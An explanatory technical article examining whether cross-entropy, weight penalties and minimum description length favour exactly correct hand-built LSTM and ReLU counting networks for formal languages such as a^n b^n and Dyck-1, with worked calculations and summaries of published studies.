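# Do standard training objectives favour the network that generalizes perfectly on formal languages?

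## Formal languages, exact networks and training objectives

A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as all strings made up of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Neural networks that read text one symbol at a time can learn many such languages approximately. For several of these languages, a person can also set the weights of a small network by hand so that its output is correct for every string, however long. Researchers call such an exact network "golden". Ordinary training rarely finds one, even when the architecture can represent it.

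When training fails to find the exact network, the cause may be the search. Gradient descent lowers the objective by adjusting the weights in small steps, and those steps may never lead to the exact network. The cause may also be the objective itself, if it gives the exact network a worse score than some inexact one, and then a better search would not help. The difference matters because a common explanation of why neural networks generalize is that gradient training has a bias toward simple solutions. A counter that goes up on every a and down on every b is a very simple solution. If the standard objectives rank it below a messier network, that explanation needs at least some qualification.

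The best-studied case is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its memory cell, from step to step. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can use one of those numbers as a counter and so match a's to b's at any length, up to the limits of the computer's arithmetic. They then trained LSTMs on strings with up to 100 a's. The networks learned to count, but the count drifted, and past 256 a's they began to accept strings with one b too many. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, point out that even 16-bit numbers can hold much larger counts, so rounding does not explain the errors.

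### The languages and the memory each one needs

Recognizing the language a^n b^n, a run of a's followed by an equal run of b's, takes one counter to track how many a's are still unmatched. The language a^n b^n c^n adds an equal run of c's and takes two counters, because matching the b's against the a's returns the first counter to zero, leaving no count to check the c's against.

Dyck-1 is the language of well-matched brackets of one type, such as (()()). One counter is again enough, provided that it never drops below zero and ends at zero. El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023) explain in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs* that nested brackets generally require a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, but when all the items are alike, it is enough to store how many there are. Dyck-2 has two types of bracket, so counting is not enough.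 The string ([)] has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type but is not well matched. A recognizer has to store the type of the last unclosed bracket, and keeping track of this as brackets close requires a stack. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) found an LSTM with a single hidden unit practically sufficient for Dyck-1, while none of their recurrent networks did well on Dyck-2.

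Parity, the least demanding of these languages, contains the strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. A single bit that flips at each 1 is enough to recognize it. Parity is therefore a regular language, the lowest class in the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts languages by the kind of grammar that generates them and the memory a machine needs to recognize them. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) explain in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* that a regular language requires only a machine with a fixed number of states. The ability to count does not correspond to the higher classes. Weiss and colleagues note that a machine with counters that takes one step per symbol can recognize a^n b^n c^n but not the palindromes, although the palindromes are in the same class as a^n b^n and a^n b^n c^n is in a higher one.

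### Predicting the next symbol

In most of the studies, the network receives a string one symbol at a time and outputs, at every step, a probability for each possible next symbol, rather than accepting or rejecting the finished string. A marker stands at the start and end of each string, and predicting that marker at the right moment amounts to accepting the string. Training uses only correct strings.

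To know what the right probabilities are, one needs a rule that generates the strings at random. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, use a grammar with a single symbol S. With probability 0.7, S turns into aSb, and with probability 0.3 it turns into nothing and the string is complete. Two rounds of the first rule and then the second give aabb. A string with n a's therefore has probability 0.3 × 0.7^n, so short strings dominate: the average n is about 2.3. Four situations cover every step of every string:

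| Read so far | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the start marker | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| one or more a's, no b yet | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| some b's, but fewer than the a's | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| as many b's as a's | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some studies, including *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021), leave out the empty string. The first symbol is then always an a, and the rest of the table does not change.

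An exact network reproduces this table at every length. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) uses this strict definition, which requires the whole output distribution to match, not just the most probable symbol. Many of the networks end in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities but cannot return exactly 0, so "exact" allows for a tiny error that does not grow with the length of the string. The table also shows that little of the task depends on the count. A network with no memory of n could get the first two rows exactly right. It would fail only to tell the last two rows apart, which affects about one step in two thousand for a string with a thousand a's.

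### How a network holds a counter

An LSTM updates each number c in its memory cell by the rule

c(new) = f · c(old) + i · g

where f, the forget gate, and i, the input gate, lie between 0 and 1, and g, the proposed change, lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its own previous state. Weiss and colleagues' construction sets f = i = 1 on counting steps and makes g equal to +1 on an a and −1 on a b. The old value then passes through whole and the step adds or removes exactly one. With f = 1 and i = 0 the counter holds still, and with both at 0 it resets. A further gate exposes the value to the rest of the network, which only has to distinguish zero from not zero.

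Exact values are difficult to reach because a gate's value comes from a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that approaches 1 without reaching it, and g comes from tanh, which approaches 1 and −1 in the same way. The gate's input has to be so large that its output is effectively 1. This is called saturation, and it usually requires large weights. Weiss and colleagues describe how, without saturation, a trained LSTM might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b. Each matched pair then leaves 0.01 behind, and after 100 pairs the counter is at 1 instead of 0, as if one b were missing. Saturation seems to be rare in trained networks. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), found it in only a few of theirs on a cursory inspection.

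The GRU, a relative of the LSTM, and the older recurrent network with tanh units cannot use this method, because their states stay between −1 and 1 and so cannot grow with the count.

A ReLU unit, which outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, can count without saturating. Its rule is h(new) = max(0, U · h(old) + step), where U is the weight on the unit's own previous value and the step depends on the symbol. For brackets, El-Naggar and colleagues proved that a single ReLU unit counts correctly if and only if U is exactly 1, the step for an opening bracket is positive, and the step for a closing bracket is exactly the negative of that step. With U at 0.99, a stored count would lose more than 60% of its value over 100 steps.

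A single ReLU unit cannot go below zero, so a closing bracket that comes too early leaves it at 0, with no trace of the mistake. El-Naggar and colleagues therefore define a looser language, semi-Dyck-1, in which surplus closing brackets may occur anywhere, and they prove their theorem for that language. Weiss and colleagues avoid this problem by using two units, one that adds up the increments and one that adds up the decrements, and comparing them. Any positive step size works, so exact networks come in families, and "the exact network" is always shorthand for one member.

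### Cross-entropy, weight penalties and description length

The standard training loss is cross-entropy. At each step the loss is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. The loss is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out. Someone could transmit a string to a receiver with the same network in about as many bits as the string's total loss. Under the correct probabilities, the loss on the string aabb is 0.51 bits for each a, 1.74 for the first b and zero for the second b and the end marker, or 2.77 bits in all. The average over the whole grammar is 2.94 bits per string, and no predictor can do better than that in the long run.

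A network can always lower its cross-entropy on a finite training set by learning patterns that occur there by chance. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on the weights. L1 adds λ times the sum of their absolute values, and L2 adds λ times the sum of their squares, where the experimenter sets λ by trial. Both push weights toward zero, on the assumption that a network with small weights is simple.

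Description length is a more literal measure of simplicity. It is |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network (the hypothesis H) and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data D with the network's help, which is the cross-entropy summed over the training strings. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum. Both terms are in bits, so the principle itself has no λ to tune. A network that takes 40 more bits to write down is preferred only if it shortens the description of the data by more than 40 bits, which becomes easier with more data.

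Short hypotheses should generalize better because there are few of them. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that in a prefix code, where no codeword is the beginning of another, at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. A short hypothesis that fits a lot of data is therefore unlikely to fit it by luck. According to the same paper, if a rule with a k-bit description fits the data perfectly, a number of examples proportional to k/ε is enough to bring the error down to ε. But that is the error on fresh data from the same distribution, and under the 0.7/0.3 grammar such data consist almost entirely of short strings. The bound alone therefore guarantees nothing about a string with a thousand a's.

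|H| depends on how one writes a network down. Lan, Geyer and colleagues introduced the code that the later studies of this group use. It turns every weight into a fraction and writes one bit for the sign, then the numerator, then the denominator. A whole number n becomes a row of 1s, a 0 as separator, and then n in binary. Thus 2 is 11010 and 5 is 1110101, and the weight +2/5 costs 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits. The published rule sets the number of leading 1s at log₂ n, rounded up, which does not quite agree with the worked example for 2. In the example the row has one 1 for each binary digit of n, so a number with L binary digits costs 2L + 1 bits. On that version the costs are:

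| Weight | As a fraction | Bits | Absolute value (L1) | Square (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 2/5 | 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 1 + 15 + 3 = 19 | 127 | 16,129 |
| 0.337 | 337/1000 | 1 + 19 + 21 = 41 | 0.337 | 0.114 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 1 + 23 + 33 = 57 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |

The two notions of simplicity rank these weights in nearly opposite orders. The weight 0.02234, an example from Abudy and colleagues, has the smallest L1 and L2 penalties in the table but takes the most bits to describe. The weight 127 has a very large L2 penalty but takes less than half as many bits as 0.337. This matters for counting networks because weights like 127 saturate gates.

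Small weights can also hold information that a penalty on size does not measure. Lan and colleagues (2024) cite a known construction that packs a stack of binary digits into one number below 1, for which the penalty would be lower than for 1. They acknowledge that the construction stores this number in a network's activations rather than its weights, and that gradient training would probably never find such a contrived solution. Weiss and colleagues add that with 32-bit arithmetic, such a stack can hold only about 15 items. A milder and more realistic concern is that a few hundred weights, each with a few more digits than the rule requires, could together record accidental features of the training sample.

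In principle, the verdict depends quite a lot on the code. If every weight took a flat 32 bits, as in ordinary computer storage, all networks of the same architecture would have the same |H|, and minimizing description length would be the same as minimizing cross-entropy. The fraction code distinguishes between these networks by treating 1/10 as simple and 1117/50,000 as not simple. Most people would share that judgement, but it is an assumption. The studies also differ in what else they count. Where the architecture can change, |H| also covers the units, their connections and their activation functions (a ReLU takes 4 bits, a step function 8). Where it is fixed, as for the LSTMs of 2024, |H| covers only the size of the hidden vector and the weights.

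Code length is also hard to minimize in practice. Moving a weight from 1/3 to 0.337 changes its value by about 1% but increases its code length from 9 bits to 41. Because of jumps like this, code length has no useful slope, so researchers who want to minimize it directly have to use search methods other than gradient descent.

### What it means for an objective to favour the exact network

The claim that an objective does or does not favour the exact network can mean four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

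The claim that a training objective favours the exact network can mean that this network is the global minimum, so that no setting of the weights scores better. A single network that scores better refutes this. Establishing it requires a proof, since trying every setting is infeasible even for an LSTM with three memory values. Because exact networks come in families, the sensible version of the claim is that some exact network is at the minimum.

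A weaker claim is that the exact network is a local minimum, meaning that no nearby setting is better. Again, one better nearby setting would refute the claim, while any number of worse ones would only support it. The claim is also easier to satisfy under description length than it sounds. Changing a weight from 1 to 1.001 lengthens its code from 7 bits to 43, so if a network's weights have short codes, almost any small change to them must save dozens of bits on the data to reduce the total. This is true whether the network is exact or wrong.

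Another possible claim is that the exact network scores better than the network that training produced. Checking this requires only the two networks' scores. The comparison doesn't show whether a third network scores better than both, but it helps determine whether the search or the objective is responsible when training fails to find the exact network. If the trained network scores better, the exact network is not the global minimum, and there is no reason to expect a more thorough search with the same objective to find it.

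Finally, the claim can mean that training started at the exact network stays there. Abudy and colleagues sensibly allow it to leave if it ends up somewhere equally good or better. The result of such a test depends on the optimizer as well as the objective. Gradient descent might stay at a point that is not a minimum because the gradient through a saturated gate is almost zero, and an optimizer can leave a real minimum if its steps are too large.

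A global minimum is also a local minimum and does at least as well as every rival, but the reverse implications do not hold. None of the four guarantees that training from random weights will find the exact network, because that depends on the search.

### Two ways to measure success

Deterministic accuracy is the share of steps with a certain next symbol at which the network gives that symbol the highest probability. In a^n b^n, these are the steps after the first b has appeared, including the one where the end marker comes next. The score is easy to read but can mislead, because a network that predicts b every time gets only the end marker wrong, as the 2023 benchmark by Lan and colleagues points out. The test set of their 2024 paper contains every string from n = 1 to n = 1,500, so such a network would make 1,500 errors in 1,125,750 steps and score 99.87% without ever recognizing the end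 of a string. Only a score of 100% is therefore very informative. The measure also ignores steps where the correct probabilities are, for example, 0.7 and 0.3, and it does not apply to the Dyck languages, where no step is certain because a new bracket may open at any point.

Abudy and colleagues use the gap from the optimum, which covers every step. It is the difference between the network's cross-entropy on a set of strings and the cross-entropy that the true probabilities would give, as a percentage of the latter. For a^n b^n the optimum is the 2.94 bits per string computed above, so a network that needs 3.23 bits has a gap of about 10%. A negative gap on training strings suggests overfitting, because the network fits that sample better than the true probabilities do. For the test, Abudy and colleagues list all strings up to a length limit and weight each by its true probability. If a network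 gives the correct symbol a probability of zero, the loss would be infinite, so they substitute a probability of 10^−10, which gives a loss of about 33 bits for that symbol.

Because of that weighting, the gap barely reflects errors on long strings. Under the 0.7/0.3 grammar, strings with more than 50 a's have a combined probability of about one in a hundred million. A network that made one such 33-bit error on every one of them would add less than a millionth of a bit to its average and would show a gap of 0.0%. A gap near zero is therefore evidence that a network has the right probabilities on the strings that the grammar usually produces, but very little evidence about longer ones. Deterministic accuracy on long strings is a better test of those, though it can only be measured up to some n. Covering every length requires a proof, and the networks of Lan, Geyer and colleagues are small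 enough to allow one. For a^n b^n, they trace the value of each unit through the four situations in the table and show that the output is right in each, to within one part in a million.

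## Why an exact network need not minimise the training loss

An exact network matches the grammar, but the training loss is computed on a finite sample, often with a penalty on the network's weights. Either the sample or the penalty can give an inexact network a lower loss. Figures below without a named study are new calculations from the 0.7/0.3 grammar, the fraction code and the published weights of a hand-built LSTM.

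### The sample's own frequencies fit it best

If the next symbol has true probabilities p and a network outputs q, the network's average cross-entropy loss is the entropy of p, which no predictor can avoid, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With unlimited data, the true probabilities therefore minimize the loss. The same identity holds on a finite sample, with the sample's frequencies in place of p. Training loss is then lowest for a network that reproduces those frequencies, and the exact network has a higher loss whenever they differ from p.

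The grammar has one free parameter, the probability of another a, which is 0.7. Suppose a sample contains T choices between another a and stopping, and a fraction p̂ of them are a. The true value then gives a total loss about T(p̂ − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) nats higher than p̂ does. Over random samples, (p̂ − 0.7)² averages 0.7 × 0.3 / T, so T cancels and the average difference is about half a nat, or 0.72 bits, whatever the sample size.

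For example, 1,000 strings contain 2,333 a's on average, with a standard deviation of 88. A sample one standard deviation above the average has 2,421 a's, so the frequency of a is 0.708. Predicting 0.708 instead of 0.7 shortens the 2,983-bit description of that sample by 0.7 bits.

Each further free parameter saves about the same number of bits, so a network that can set a separate stopping probability after one a, after two a's and so on saves roughly 7 bits with ten such parameters. The effect also occurs with real samples. The exact a^n b^n network of Abudy and colleagues needs 1,531.77 bits to encode their training data, but their search found another network, whose own code is equally long, that needs 1,529.39.

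One could fairly call the error in this single probability trivial, the word Lan and colleagues use in a footnote about minimizing cross-entropy alone. A network that predicts 0.708 still counts correctly at every length, and nobody would say that it had failed to learn a^n b^n. A hand-written grammar fitted to the same strings would be off by the same amount. The half-nat argument refutes only the claim that a network with exactly the right output distribution is the global minimum.

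A network with enough capacity to memorize the training set reaches the lowest loss by giving each string its frequency in the sample and every other string a probability of zero. The longest string in the training set of Lan and colleagues has 21 a's, so such a network would predict a b with certainty after the 21st a. About one newly sampled string in 2,560 has more a's than that, and the network's loss on each of these would be infinite. An LSTM with three memory values may well be too small to memorize the sample this closely, so this argument does not show that minimizing the loss breaks its counter. Showing that would require working out how much the loss depends on counting.

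### Long strings are too rare to matter

Errors on long strings barely change the training loss or its gap from the optimum, because the probability that a string has n or more a's is only 0.7^n. The best LSTM that Lan and colleagues trained first fails at n = 73, and only about one string in 200 billion is that long. At 33 bits per failure, these errors add 1.6 × 10^−10 bits to an average loss of 2.94. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 2.94 are 2.4 × 10^−7 apart, so 32-bit arithmetic would give the exact network and the failing one the same loss. This calculation uses the true distribution, and on a sample that stops at 21 a's, the failures at 73 add nothing to the loss.

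The effect is much smaller than the 0.72 bits a network gains by adjusting one probability to the sample. The table shows where the two balance, again at 33 bits per failure.

| Strings in the sample | n that about one string reaches | n beyond which failing costs less than 0.72 bits in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 | 30 |
| 1 million | 39 | 49 |
| 1 billion | 58 | 69 |

Doubling the sample increases these lengths by only about two a's. A different training distribution would change them, but every finite sample has a longest string, and the training loss does not directly constrain what a network does on longer ones.

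Short strings could still constrain counting on long ones indirectly, because the same weights do the counting at every length. A counter that fails at n = 73 also leaks at n = 5. But the leak affects the loss only through the output. If each matched pair leaves 0.01 behind, the counter stands at 0.05 after five pairs, and the rest of the network only has to distinguish a count of 0 from a count of 1. A steeper readout can make the effect on the probabilities arbitrarily small. Training can therefore remove nearly all of the loss that a leak causes on short strings without repairing the leak, so an exact counter ends up with only a slightly lower loss than a leaky one.

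### A penalty pulls saturated gates open

An L1 or L2 penalty does favour some networks over others, and in an LSTM it favours those that count inexactly. In their hand-built LSTM, Lan and colleagues saturate the gates with the value 127, the largest whole number that fits in 7 bits. The slope of a sigmoid at 127 is about 7 × 10^−56, which is smaller than any positive number in 32-bit arithmetic. The cross-entropy gradient through the gate is therefore zero, but with λ = 0.1, the smallest value in their experiments, the penalty's gradient is 0.1 for L1 and 25.4 for L2. The weight moves for any λ distinguishable from zero in computer arithmetic.

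The penalty shrinks the weight until the gate leaks enough that shrinking it further would raise the loss by more than it lowers the penalty. This point depends on how sensitive the loss is to a leak. If the loss changes by 1 nat per unit of change in the gate, the weight under L1 settles where the sigmoid's slope equals λ. That is at 6.9 for λ = 0.001 and 13.8 for λ = 0.000001. For λ = 0.1, it is only 2.1, and the gate keeps 89% of the memory at each step and about 30% after ten steps.

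Even a small leak makes long counts inaccurate. A forget gate with a bias of 5 is nearly saturated and keeps 0.9933 of the memory per step, but only about half of a stored value is left after 100 steps. Counting makes the error worse because the amount lost at each step is proportional to the count. For small leaks, the total lost over n a's and n b's is about (1 − f) · n², where f is the gate's value, because the count averages n/2 over 2n steps. With f = 0.9933, the count is about half a unit off at n = 9, and after 100 a's it returns to zero at the 59th b instead of the 100th. Because the loss grows with n², halving the leak extends the reliable length by only about 40%.

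The L1 penalty is also much larger than the cross-entropy loss. The absolute values of the weights and biases in the recurrent part of the hand-built network add up to 2,413, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is 241, while the cross-entropy is about 0.36 nats per step.

The penalty on an exact network can be far smaller than it is with 127, because in 32-bit arithmetic a sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17. Even this smaller penalty pulls the forget gate toward values below 1, which make the count leak. The argument also depends on penalising biases, because the hand-built network uses them to saturate its forget gates. If the experimenter exempts biases, the pull on those gates disappears. The weights that set the steps of +1 and −1 would still shrink, but L1 and L2 pull on both equally, and steps of equal size count correctly.

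A ReLU counter has no gate to saturate, but the weight U on its own previous value must be exactly 1. If U = 1 minimizes the unpenalized loss, the loss has zero slope there. An L2 penalty of λU² adds a slope of 2λ at that point, so any positive λ moves the minimum below 1. The minimum stays close to 1 if the unpenalized loss rises steeply on both sides.

### When an extra parameter pays for itself

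Description length is the number of bits needed to encode both the network and the sample, so it includes the parameters that a network uses to copy the sample. A probability estimated from N strings is uncertain by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so it makes sense to encode it to about that precision. This takes about ½ log₂ N bits, or 5 bits for 1,000 strings and 10 bits for a million. A parameter that fits only noise shortens the encoding of the sample by 0.72 bits on average, so including it increases the total length. A parameter that captures a real regularity shortens the encoding of the sample by an amount proportional to N, which exceeds the parameter's own length once N is large enough.

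This can take a while, for example if the probability of another *a* is one of the network's weights, written in the fraction code. The true value, 7/10, then competes with simpler fractions.

| Probability of another a | Bits to write down | Extra loss per string, in bits | Shortest expected total for samples of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9 | 0.396 | up to 5 strings |
| 2/3 | 11 | 0.012 | 6 to about 405 |
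| 5/7 | 15 | 0.0024 | about 406 to 839 |
| 7/10 | 17 | 0 | about 840 or more |

With fewer than about 840 strings, a network that is inexact in the strict sense therefore has the shortest total on average. As with the copied frequencies, this inexactness is harmless because it does not affect the count.

The counter soon saves more bits than it adds. A network without one has to guess at each b whether the string is over. In the version of the grammar without the empty string, these guesses add 2.94 bits per string, as much as predicting the length of the run of a's. The exact network of Abudy and colleagues takes 139 bits to write down. From 48 strings on, its total description length, counting both network and data, would be shorter than that of a network without a counter, even if that network took no bits to write down.

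Replacing cross-entropy with description length does not make long strings more common, so fitting the data better cannot save enough bits to justify a counter that is right at n = 1,000 rather than n = 50. Any preference for such a counter has to come from |H|, the encoding length of the network. For a ReLU counter, |H| does favour the exact weight. The weight 1 takes 7 bits and 0.99, written as 99/100, takes 31, so the exact value saves 24 bits.

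For an LSTM, the same code can favour the wrong network. The table shows the effect of changing only the forget-gate bias of the memory value that the hand-built LSTM uses to count.

| Forget-gate bias | Bits | Square (L2) | First n at which the network fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 11 | 49 | about 26 |
| 15 | 13 | 225 | about 1,400 |
| 31 | 15 | 961 | none in 32-bit arithmetic |
| 127 | 19 | 16,129 | none in 32-bit arithmetic |

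Replacing the bias of 127 with 7 shortens the network by 8 bits. On 1,000 strings, it lengthens the description of the data by about half a bit on average. The total description length therefore falls, but the resulting network treats 26 a's followed by 25 b's as a complete string. With more than about 4,000 strings, a bias of 15 gives a smaller total than 7. No realistic amount of data would then justify the 2 additional bits needed for a bias of 31, because a string with 1,400 a's has a probability of about 10^−217.

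So the hand-built LSTM is not the global minimum of description length under this code, because an inexact network scores better. Lan and colleagues accept that a network could score better and perform worse, but consider it unlikely with a reasonable code. The calculation does not contradict their measurements, which cover the area around the exact network on a plotted grid. It also does not rule out another exact LSTM with a still shorter code. It does show that description length favours exact counting only where the exact constants take few bits to write.

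This result depends on the code as much as on the network. If a code used the same number of bits for every whole number up to 127, the choice between 15 and 31 would depend only on the data, which barely distinguish them. A code designed for LSTMs could have a one-bit symbol for "gate fully open", and the objective would then clearly favour the exact network. The only formal requirement is that the code be decodable, which means that the sum of 2^(−length) over all networks is at most 1, so any one network can have a short code but not all of them can. The fraction code has to be justified as a natural measure of simplicity, chosen without regard to which network it favours.

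### What a short description guarantees

The formal argument for short descriptions needs no particular code. Consider a predictor that is wrong on more than a share ε of fresh examples. It gets n independent examples all right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^n, which is below e^(−εn). With at most 2^k predictors of k bits or fewer, many examples make it unlikely that any of them is both that bad and consistent with the data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* gives the standard result in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor of k bits that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most

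(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

The shortest predictor that fits the data is never longer than the true rule, so the true rule's length can replace k in the bound. For a 139-bit rule and δ = 0.01, the bound on the error rate is 101/n, which is 1% for 10,100 examples.

Strings with 13 or more a's make up just under 1% of the 0.7/0.3 distribution, so a predictor that failed on all of them would still satisfy this guarantee. With this bound, excluding a failure at n = 73 would take about 20 trillion examples. The bound also applies only to answers that are right or wrong, not to predicted probabilities.

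Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, extend the argument to ReLU networks. They define a small programming language with addition, comparisons, if-statements and for-loops over non-negative whole numbers, and show how to turn any such program into a feedforward (non-recurrent) network that gives the same output. They write the network's whole-number weights as a string of symbols, in which a repeated stretch adds only its own length plus the number of repetitions to the description length. A loop becomes many identical layers, so its description stays short.

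Their main theorem concerns a program with L statements and V variables whose values never exceed B. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and the shortest network that fits all the examples has an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is

n = (c · L³V² · ln B + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where c is a fixed constant. The proof compares the network built from the program with the shortest network that fits. Both are short and both agree with the data. There are few short networks, and two that disagree on a share ε of inputs are unlikely to agree on all n examples.

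The main example is testing whether a number is prime, which a program of 11 statements and 9 variables can do. The learner does not need a definition of a prime. On average over samples, the network's error rate is at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Since about one number in ln N is prime, the network does better than always answering "not prime" once n is much larger than (ln N)².

The constants make the result less impressive. For N equal to one million, L³V² ln B is about 3 million. Always answering "not prime" is wrong for 7.8% of the numbers, so the theorem needs about 38 million times c examples to guarantee a lower error rate. That is more than the one million numbers available unless c is below 1/38. Chatterjee and Sudijono expect a more careful count to reduce the dependence on L and V.

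With little data, the shortest network can be the wrong one here as well. They note that if the sample contains no primes, the shortest network outputs 0 for every input. For 20 random numbers below a million, the chance of such a sample is about 20%. A network that must fit every example also has to store any wrong labels as exceptions. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error rate becomes a multiple of ρ plus a term that shrinks with n, and the multiple grows with ln B. Minimizing |H| + |D:H| does not require a perfect fit, so it can encode these exceptions in |D:H| instead of in the network.

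The theorem does not cover a^n b^n, because its programs take a fixed number of inputs and have no arrays, so they cannot read a string of arbitrary length. The network also depends on N, and Chatterjee and Sudijono say that their results do not cover length generalization. The only way they offer to find the shortest network is brute-force search, and they prove nothing about gradient training.

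### Outside the training domain

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* mainly concerns what happens where the bound no longer applies. Its example is very close to a^n b^n. Suppose the task is to accept exactly the strings of n 0s followed by n 1s, with n at least 1, and the training set consists of all 31 binary strings of up to four symbols. A rule that accepts only 01 and 0011 makes no error on this set. This rule can have a shorter description than the general rule, and the shortest-description learner then chooses it and rejects every longer string of the language.

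Listing the training strings becomes a poor alternative to a general rule as the strings get longer. Writing out 01, 0011 and so on up to m 0s takes m(m + 1) symbols, which is 6 for m = 2 but 156 for m = 12, while the length of the rule stays fixed. The leaky LSTM counter is harder to rule out because its description does not grow with the training strings either.

The paper's theorems concern two learners that both choose the shortest predictor consistent with the data. One reads the whole written record of a computation (its chain of thought), and the other reads only the part that belongs to the current subproblem. This difference hardly matters on the training distribution. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can work out which part of the record is relevant using a fixed number of extra layers and a constant factor more parameters, so the bound on the first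 learner's error rate grows by at most roughly a constant factor. The same reasoning applies to any change in how predictors are encoded that lengthens every description by at most a constant factor. The two encodings give similar guarantees on the training distribution, but they may select different predictors, which can disagree outside it.

The paper proves that a shorter description can be a warning sign about behaviour outside the distribution. Suppose a predictor reads the whole record, fits the training data, and has a shorter description than any fitting predictor that reads only the relevant part. Then its answer to at least one training example must change when it is given the relevant part alone, so it depends on irrelevant context. If its answers never changed, it would still fit the data when given only the relevant part. It would then be a fitting predictor that reads only the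 relevant part, and so could not have a shorter description than all of them.

The paper's remedy is to restrict what the learner can read, which works when the correct answer depends on a small, identifiable part of the input. In a^n b^n, however, the answer depends on every symbol so far. The designer could reduce the string in advance to its number of unmatched a's, but would then be supplying the counter that the learner was supposed to learn.

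## Loss measured around hand-built counting networks

In each of two studies, experimenters set the weights of a small network by hand so that it counted exactly, then changed them slightly and recorded the training loss. These measurements can be compared with the previous section's derivation. As before, any figure not attributed to a study is a new calculation, here based on the published set-ups and results.

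### What exact counting requires of a single ReLU unit

El-Naggar and colleagues studied the smallest case, a single ReLU unit with weight U on its own previous value. The unit adds a for an opening bracket and b for a closing bracket. It starts at 0 and accepts a string if it ends at 0. They prove that it accepts exactly the strings of semi-Dyck-1 if and only if a = −b, a > 0 and U = 1. To show that these conditions are necessary, they work out the conditions that each of a few families of strings imposes on the unit.

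A single opening bracket must leave a positive value, so a > 0. A single closing bracket belongs to semi-Dyck-1 and must leave 0, so b cannot be positive. Two opening brackets leave a(1 + U), which must also be positive, so U > −1.

Now take n opening brackets followed by n closing ones, which have to leave 0. Before the unit cuts off negative values, the result is

(a·U^n + b)(1 + U + … + U^(n−1)).

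If U were above 1, U^n would grow without limit, and for some n the term a·U^n would outweigh b and leave a remainder. So U is at most 1. If the string has one fewer closing bracket, a bracket remains open and the value has to be positive. But if U were between −1 and 1, the effect of early steps would fade, and for large n the value would approach b/(1 − U), which is negative unless b is 0. The published proof skips the case b = 0, but two short strings rule it out, because () would require U to be at most 0 and (() would require it to be above 0. This leaves only U = 1.

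With U = 1, the string gives a + b, which therefore cannot be positive. A string of n opening brackets and n − 1 closing ones gives na + (n − 1)b, which is positive for every n only if a + b is not negative. So a + b = 0, which means a = −b. The converse holds because a unit that meets the conditions is an ordinary counter with its values multiplied by a.

The proof needs arbitrarily large n, but n is bounded in any training set. El-Naggar and colleagues trained on strings of at most 50 symbols, so no string has more than 25 opening brackets. With U = 1 and b = −1, any a with 0.96 < a ≤ 1 then gives the right answer (zero or nonzero) at every step of every such string. So these counters all have perfect accuracy on the training data, and which of them has the lowest loss is an open question.

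### The grid of nearby weights

To measure a loss, El-Naggar and colleagues give the network two sigmoid output units. One has to output 1 at every step, and they keep it only for comparability with earlier work. The other has to output 1 while a bracket is open and 0 when the string so far is balanced, and an output above 0.5 counts as 1. Their hand-set network has a = 1, b = −1 and U = 1, with output biases of 1 and −0.5. It makes no mistakes on any of their test sets, which include strings with brackets nested 1,000 deep.

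They then varied U from 0.9995 to 1.0005 in steps of 0.0001 and a from 0.98 to 1.02 in steps of 0.004, which gives 121 networks with the exact one in the centre. For each network they computed the cross-entropy and the mean squared error on 5,000 Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols. They also recorded the first point of failure, the position of the first wrong output, on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. Every network except the exact one failed, but neither loss was lowest for the exact network. This was also true in further grids with the magnitude of b between 0.5 and 2, where the losses changed very little. El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that minimizing either loss will probably not lead to a network that counts exactly.

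The result depends on the output layer, though, which the grid holds fixed. With an output weight of 1, the output is 0.378 when the counter is at 0 and 0.622 when it is at 1. Both are on the right side of 0.5, but so close to it that the loss is 0.474 nats in each case. Only about 5% of the steps in these strings are balanced. At the other 95%, the loss falls as the counter rises, so slightly increasing a lowers the loss at more steps than it raises it.

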